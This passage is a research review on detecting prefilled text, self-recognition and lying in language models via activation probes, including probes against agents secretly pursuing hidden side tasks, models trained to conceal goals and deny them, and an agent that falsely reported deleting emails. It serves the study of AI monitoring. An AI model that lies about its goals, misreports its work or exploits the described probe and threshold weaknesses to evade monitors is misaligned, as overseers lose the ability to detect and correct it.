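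The researchers then told Llama that its answer might have a prefilled opening, and asked it to finish the answer, analyse it and give a verdict. In every attention head, each token has a key, which determines how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive. A model caches both so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Key-value patching replaces some of these cached entries, rather than the residual stream, with those from another run. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers replaced only the entries for the user's question.

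When a short prefill such as "Haggis is" started Llama's answer, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Overwriting the open question's entries with those from the matching specific question reduced this probability to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite patch made Llama label an answer it had written freely as prefilled. This worked in five of eight topics when the patch started at the first generated token, and in all eight when counting success at any of the starting points tried.

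The most informative patches began after the answer was complete. They changed the verdict without changing the answer's own activations, including any record of surprise at the prefill. The verdict therefore could not have depended on that record alone, so Llama must have used the question again when judging the answer.

### Splitting the patch

Llama could still have routed this late comparison through its representation of surprise. To check, the researchers took a subspace that covered all the entropy and surprise centroids. At each layer they computed the attention output o with the original entries and again with the patched ones, and split the difference d into two perpendicular parts:

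d = o(patched) − o(original) = Pd + (d − Pd)

Here P keeps only the part in the entropy and surprise subspace. Adding only that part did not change Llama's verdict from what it was without a patch, while adding only the part outside the subspace reproduced the full effect.

A split doesn't always separate the relevant information this cleanly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 27B detects concept vectors added to its activations. It split each vector into a part along one direction and the remainder. For concepts that Gemma usually detected, replacing the first part with that of a concept it usually missed lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing only the remainder lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts carried relevant information.

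For Llama, the result shows that the information behind the verdict enters outside the subspace. It is weaker evidence about later layers, which could turn that information into a representation of surprise and base the verdict on that. To rule this out, the researchers would have to hold the surprise component at its unpatched value in every later layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did with word components in their J-lens experiment.

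The inner part may have failed because it was too small to affect anything. If each of the 16 sets had 20 centroids, they would span at most 320 of Llama's 8,192 dimensions, and a random difference would have about 4% of its squared length in that span. To check this, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would be a fair comparison, and scaling up the inner part would make the test more demanding.

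The study also did not test in both directions whether the mechanisms are separate. It reports no verdicts after steering along surprise, and no output entropy after key-value patching. If the mechanisms are fully separate, steering should change entropy but not the verdict, and patching should do the reverse. Asvin G. and Lindsey also leave open how the model recognises its own text, how surprise alters entropy, and what happens in agent tasks, where a model's own text alternates with files and tool output. They suspect that recognition draws on several cues, including style, character and stored plans.

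### Intentions, injected concepts and style

The question's stored keys and values contain both its wording and any plan for the answer, and the patch replaced both. Llama may therefore have compared the opening "Haggis is" with the patched question, without using an earlier plan.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separated the two mechanisms more clearly in Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but prefilled its reply with a random word. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added the concept vector for the prefilled word to the activations at the sentence, leaving the text unchanged. Claude now said it had meant the word more often than when the added vector was for a random word. Adding the prefilled word's vector after the reply had no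 such effect, so the concept had to be present beforehand.

The best layer for this was slightly over halfway through the model, while the best layer for noticing an injected concept was about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign of separate mechanisms, but the evidence is only suggestive because the experiments also differed in their prompts and in what the model had to compare.

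The order in which abilities appear during training gives a similar hint. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that OLMo 3.1 32B could tell injected concepts from no injection only after DPO. In the closely related OLMo 3, entropy was already lower on the model's own text after supervised fine-tuning. An ability can't depend on one that arises later, but the two may still share parts.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in behaviour, between detecting inserted text and resisting it. They chose questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other option. The model detected the text if it answered "not me" when asked about it, and resisted the text if it returned to its original preference. When the inserted text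 was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 35% of cases and resisted it in 48.6%. It never flagged unaltered reasoning, so its balanced accuracy at detection was about (35 + 100) ÷ 2, or 67.5%.

Across models and conditions, detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08. Restyling the inserted reasoning with another model made Anthropic's models detect it more often but hardly changed resistance. Arguing against the model's preference, instead of for it, greatly increased resistance in all eight models and had a much smaller effect on detection. Together, these interventions changed each behaviour with much less effect on the other, which the activation study of Llama did not do. But resistance doesn't necessarily show recognition, because a model that prefers indie games may go back to arguing for them even if it treats the inserted text as its own. Wang and colleagues had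 no access to activations that could settle this.

Explicit recognition also depends heavily on the question. *Know Thyself?* (2025) showed ten models various texts and asked whether they had written them. Most models rarely said yes, and when asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than guessing. The activations may still contain information about the author even when a model's verbal report is poor.

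### Attributing text from activations

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to separate its summaries from the BBC's own. Without access to the article, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.986 or higher, while a baseline that used only how predictable the text was to the model scored between 0.32 and 0.52. With the article included, the baseline rose to at least 0.97.

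Length and formatting explain little of this. When the researchers removed capitals and punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. But they don't report results from a word-frequency classifier, so vocabulary may still explain much of the result.

The larger problem is that a classifier could succeed by detecting machine-written text in general, because people wrote all the negative examples. The table shows accuracy when other models wrote the summaries, with the same classifier and the same model supplying the activations.

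| Model supplying the activations | Ministral 3 8B summaries | Llama 3.1 8B summaries | Llama 3.2 1B summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.9% | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1% | 94.9% | 97.7% |

The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on Ministral's summaries than on Llama's own, so it evidently learned a lot about machine text that isn't specific to Llama. Ministral's classifier is more selective, but it still classified most Llama summaries as machine-written. A test of self-recognition would use other models' summaries as negative examples in training, as the five-model entropy comparison did when measuring the effect.

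In a second experiment, Ardoin and colleagues planted an artificial signature. While Llama 3.1 8B wrote, they added one of two random vectors, with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, to a middle layer. An unaltered copy of the model then read the text, and a small neural network identified the vector from the copy's activations with an F1 score of 0.991. Checking which vector the activations resembled more was right 84.6% of the time. The vector therefore leaves some trace in the choice of words. Because the researchers know which vector they added, the experiment is a useful test of whether a method can recover a signature, but it doesn't show how models recognise their ordinary text.

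### Invented words and activation measures

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) makes the bolder claim that a model can accurately describe its own processing. Dadfar asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "What are you?", and to invent words for what they found. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, the count of words such as "loop" and "recursive" correlated with autocorrelation in layer 5 (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). Autocorrelation here means how closely the length of the activation at one token follows its length at the previous token.

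As a control, Dadfar had Llama write about roller coasters, knitting and other subjects that involve loops. The loop words were nine times as frequent, but the correlation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the link is specific to self-examination. But the control had only 25 runs, and the 95% interval for its correlation, about −0.35 to 0.44, reaches the original value. A direct comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10.

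Qwen 2.5 32B provides better evidence that the two conditions differ. Its use of "mirror" words had a correlation of 0.62 with slow oscillations in activation length during self-examination, but −0.09 in descriptions (p ≈ 0.002 for the difference). However, the words and measures that matched in Qwen were different from those in Llama, so this replicates the general idea but not the specific finding.

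Dadfar corrected for nine tests, described as specified in advance but not registered anywhere. The study defines five groups of words and six activation measures for Llama, and three groups and five usable measures for Qwen. That allows 5 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 45 pairings of a word group with a measure, even before steering. Correcting for all of them would require p < 0.05 ÷ 45, or about 0.001. The main Llama result would miss that threshold, while the main Qwen results, each with p < 0.0001, would pass.

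Dadfar also tested ten ordinary words against five measures. Of these 50 tests, 16 were significant at 0.05, when chance alone would produce two or three. Most involved the measure of slow oscillations, which grows with text length, so Dadfar sensibly divided it by the number of tokens. But the word "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the loop words. The model uses "pull" to label its numbered steps, so the word's count probably reflects how many steps the model wrote. Dadfar chose not to adjust the loop result for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text. An adjusted figure would still have helped readers judge that argument.

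Dadfar compared activations at the word "glint" in self-examination and in descriptions of a lake, and used the difference as a steering direction. Adding it to Llama 70B raised the density of introspective words from 13.84 to 16.59 per 1,000 characters. This shows that the direction can make the model use such words more often, but not that the words are accurate.

A simpler explanation is repetition. If a run repeats itself, it may use "loop" and "recursive" over and over, and the repeated text will also produce similar activations. The words and the measure would then correlate because both reflect the same text. Descriptive essays that rarely repeat themselves would show no such link, however often they mention loops. Dadfar proposes checking whether autocorrelation is higher in the parts of a run where "loop" appears, but repetition could produce that pattern too. A better control would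 be to have a different model read the finished text. If its activations matched the word counts just as well, the counts would reflect the text rather than the state of the model that wrote it.

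## Testing signatures on new tasks and under role-play

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. These examples have the same templates, subjects and instructions as the training examples, so they also have the same confounds. If every lie in a dataset follows the instruction "Answer dishonestly" and every truthful answer follows "Answer honestly", a probe that detects the instruction will do as well on the held-out examples as one that detects lying.

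A new dataset is a weak test of a probe if it has the same design as the dataset used to train it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from a dataset where the lies and honest answers had identical wording and only the instructions before them differed. On a second dataset with the same design, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. On a third, where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

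Stronger tests change something that the training examples had in common:

| What changes | Example for lying | What the change can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Train on the locations of cities, test on ethics | Reliance on vocabulary |
| Format | Train on plain statements, test on negations or dialogue | Reliance on words such as "not" |
| Origin of the text | Train on inserted sentences, test on the model's own replies | Reliance on how probable the text is |
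| Instructions | Train on orders to lie, test on lies told under pressure or in a role | Reliance on the prompt |
| Model | Repeat the procedure in another model, or after further training | A pattern peculiar to one network |

### New topics, instructions and models

Probes often still work when the topic changes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes performed barely above chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so a shared direction exists even though training on a single kind of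 truth did not find it.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies, which Llama 3.1 70B was ordered to tell, with spontaneous lies, which it had only an incentive to tell. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels discouraged the probes from learning shortcuts. Another likely reason is that every prompt in the spontaneous set contained an incentive, so the prompt revealed little about whether the model would lie. A probe at the last token of those prompts reached only 0.604.

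Further training can be a harder test than a new prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, and kept only denials that the chain of thought showed to be knowingly false. A probe based on instructed lies had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52 on these denials. A second probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

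The researchers produced some of the same denials by prompting alone, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. The first probe still did poorly, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The second probe's score recovered to 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

Changing the language, by contrast, made no difference in *Rift*, where a probe trained on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between model families was less robust and weakened when the researchers matched text lengths.

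### Falsehoods told in a role

Playing a role changes what a model asserts but not what it can recall. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues therefore used role-play to test eight earlier probes for truth, deception and lying, one of them in two versions. Three models answered questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The dataset has 8,916 answers, and a researcher reviewed the questions and answers by hand.

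In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt, so the truthful answer was out of character, usually less probable, and against the instruction to play the role.

The researchers suspected that these properties misled the probes, and built a separate test for each:

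- **Likelihood.** The model sees a long quiz that rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer 42.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the probe has to rank "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, above "[11]", which is false but follows it.

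The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and the new one.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
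| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Llama, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three confounder tests. All but one failed the compliance test, and that one scored 0.000 on persona belief. When the researchers placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so inserted text alone doesn't explain the drop in the second column.

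The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. It reads the model's activations at the token that ends the model's turn. The training data includes plain statements, negated statements, and questions that come with an order to answer wrongly. One prompt, for example, orders the model to answer "No" to every question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, and "Yes" is labeled honest even though it disobeys the order. Adding such questions to the chat-statement data raised the AUROC under the character prompts from 0.885 to 0.975, even without the chemical symbols.

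The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confounds, as they acknowledge. The result under the character prompts is better evidence, but the truthful and false answers there also differ in style. In the Moon-landing example, the truthful answer cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", and the false one begins "It's obvious that the government faked" the landing. The probe was also weaker on fictional characters. In Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

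The three confounds don't explain all the failures, either. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the character prompts. One possible reason is that a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is lying according to his own beliefs. The probe's output may reflect the character's beliefs, which counts as an error only because von Klinski and colleagues define lying by the default assistant's beliefs. Ying and colleagues made the opposite choice in one dataset, where the prompt asks for a dishonest character and a true statement counts as the lie. A probe could do well under both definitions only if it also represented which one applies.

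### When the true answer and the instructed answer coincide

The compliance test shows that even a perfectly clean dataset can confound the true answer with the instructed one. If a model always complies with instructions to tell the truth, the two answers are the same, and a probe can learn either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for which value, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

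| Trial | True answer | Prescribed answer | Training on allies only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit 0 | 0 | 0 | Included | Included |
| Ally, bit 1 | 1 | 1 | Included | Included |
| Rival, bit 0 | 0 | 1 | Left out | Included |
| Rival, bit 1 | 1 | 0 | Left out | Included |

In the first two rows the two answers are the same. Training a probe on allies to predict the true answer is therefore the same calculation as training it to predict the prescribed answer, and gives the same weights. On rival trials the answers are opposites, so the scores of this one probe must satisfy

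AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

With all four rows in the training data, no probe can fit both answers, and the labels determine which one it learns.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe with mixed training could still recover the truth on rival trials from the final layer's activations, with an AUROC of 1.000. On the same activations, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. This low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.994.

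Aliasing makes such a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969.

Held-out examples can't reveal the ambiguity if they also come from ally trials. Jayabahu tested two probes on one wording of the system prompt. The first was trained on that wording, and the second was trained on a different wording and used unchanged. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

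The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, including some labelled lies, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. The probe could also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two queues. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence against simple copying, but the model in this version lied on only some rival trials, and attempts to use reward to train a model to lie consistently failed.

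Steering with the mixed probe's direction had little effect. In the reward-trained Gemma model, it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even with a vector 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In a Gemma model that lied because of its instructions, the ally-trained direction changed behaviour more than the mixed one, although it detected truth less well. A much longer vector made a Qwen model more truthful when the bit was 1, but the vector may have pushed the model towards answering 1 regardless of the bit. Telling the truth requires a push towards 1 on some trials and towards 0 on others, so adding the same vector on every trial is a poor test of whether the model uses the bit.

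An apparent difference between lying after reward training and lying on instruction also disappeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when the model was instructed to lie, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. In pairs of models from other families that behaved alike, the scores at the answer were the same.

### The same words, true or false

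Comparing identically worded lies and honest answers directly controls for wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies from open models. In one part of the collection, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although they have shown that they know it. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether the reply denied knowledge, without using activations, separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

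The researchers then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Three directions based on the difference between dishonest and honest characters scored between 0.712 and 0.721. These scores are within the range expected by chance, since the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

A direction for knowledge did better, scoring 0.793. The researchers built it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction also beat the random ones clearly in Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so differences in subject matter may have contributed to the results.

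### Probes that detected deception well

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better transfer in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, balanced by label and controlled for length. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the dataset includes all four combinations of an honest or dishonest first answer with an honest or dishonest reply to that question. Neither an earlier lie nor the word "no" therefore determines the label, much as mixed training prevents aliasing in Jayabahu's game. Their larger probes also combine several layers and many tokens, whereas most earlier probes read a single layer.

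They tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while using computer tools. On two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models monitoring the agents' visible actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

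The agents received the second task in a system prompt that the monitors couldn't see, and the activations may contain traces of it. But the honest examples included steps from the same runs before the agent began the second task, so detecting the prompt alone would not have been enough. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data itself, so the detection rates are somewhat optimistic.

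A second set of tests used models trained to have a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one had the goal and was lying. The probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The difference in the two models' weights might also have shifted the probe's score, so the researchers compared denials of real and absent goals within each model. The AUROC in these comparisons was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models.

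The probe's median AUROC of 0.908 is a clear improvement on the near-chance results that Cooney and colleagues found for earlier probes. But activations may not have been necessary, because the probabilities that the models gave to admitting or denying a falsehood, when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913.

Role-play remained a problem with the eighth model, which promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. Its probe detected 94% of false denials to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the model's denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not "believe" it has the goal. Whether or not that is correct, an auditor who questioned the model only in that role would miss the goal.

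### A high AUROC with few detections

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on agents that handled email, shopping and similar errands under pressure. One agent used up its search quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the requested emails. A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with a false claim (18.9%). It caught 56.8% of them when the false-alarm rate was 2% and all of them when it was 5%.

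These figures are compatible because the AUROC is the average detection rate over all possible false-alarm rates, from 0 to 100%. The first percentage point counts for only a hundredth of the total. A probe that caught nothing below 1% and everything above it would still score 0.99. If the detection rate rises in a straight line between the reported points, the probe's score breaks down as follows:

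| False-alarm rate | Average detection rate | Contribution to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 9.5% | 0.001 |
| 1–2% | 37.9% | 0.004 |
| 2–5% | 78.4% | 0.024 |
| 5–100% | 100% | 0.950 |

The contributions add up to about 0.98. Almost all of the score comes from false-alarm rates too high for a monitor that checks thousands of honest runs a day.

The calculation is approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a run averaged 16 turns. The 18.9% comes from only 37 positive runs, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 34%. Gemini models made the false claims, but the researchers obtained activations by replaying the text through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe therefore had no access to the Gemini models' internal states and could detect only what a reader can find in the transcript, such as a report of success after an error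 message.

A threshold can also fail to transfer even when the ranking transfers. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on lies about hazardous knowledge. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, it caught none of the 139 lies. Presumably, all the scores in the new setting had shifted below the old threshold. When the researchers set the threshold separately on each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors they compared still caught fewer than half of the lies on average.

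Small errors in setting the threshold can change a study's main result. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the code that set the threshold for a well-known earlier probe. After the correction, the probe's reported detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. A study should therefore set the threshold on honest examples that come from the intended use and are separate from the test data, then report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on that test data.

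### What transfer proves

Successful transfer rules out any explanation that depends on what the new test changed, but not confounds that stayed the same. In most datasets, honest answers comply with the prompt or with the model's training to be honest, so a probe for compliance could transfer across topics, languages and models without detecting lying itself. The bracket test exposed such probes because it reversed the usual relation between compliance and truth.

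Wide transfer also doesn't show that a direction affects the output. Ying and colleagues separated directions that worked for all kinds of truth from ones that worked for a single kind, and steered Llama 3.1 8B along each on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the narrow directions made the correct answer slightly more probable relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it less probable. The effects were small, and testing on factual questions favoured the narrow factual directions. Still, a general direction may be a sum of several narrow ones, useful for detection even if the model never uses the sum itself.

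Similarly, Luikham found that directions from the last prompt token steered best, even though that token contained almost no readable sign of a coming lie in the spontaneous prompts. Subtracting the direction derived from spontaneous lies made 86% of fabricated answers honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions.

Failed transfer is also ambiguous. The original signature may have been a confound, or the model may use a real mechanism only for one kind of task, as the limited transfer of some memorisation circuits suggests. If the model has been trained further, the mechanism may still exist but its direction may have changed. Refitting the probe on the new task can show whether the information is still there, but the refitted probe may have learned a new confound. Patching along the original direction in both tasks would help, because it should change the output in the first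 task if the signature reflects a task-specific mechanism, but in neither task if it is a confound.

Aliasing also affects the contrast between recall and reasoning. If a dataset labels answers by whether the prompt asked for step-by-step work, and the model always complies, the requested mode and the apparent mode coincide. To separate them from the mode the model actually used, the dataset needs mixed conditions, such as familiar questions that the model answers from memory even when asked to derive the answer, and unfamiliar questions that it has to work out even when asked to reply immediately.
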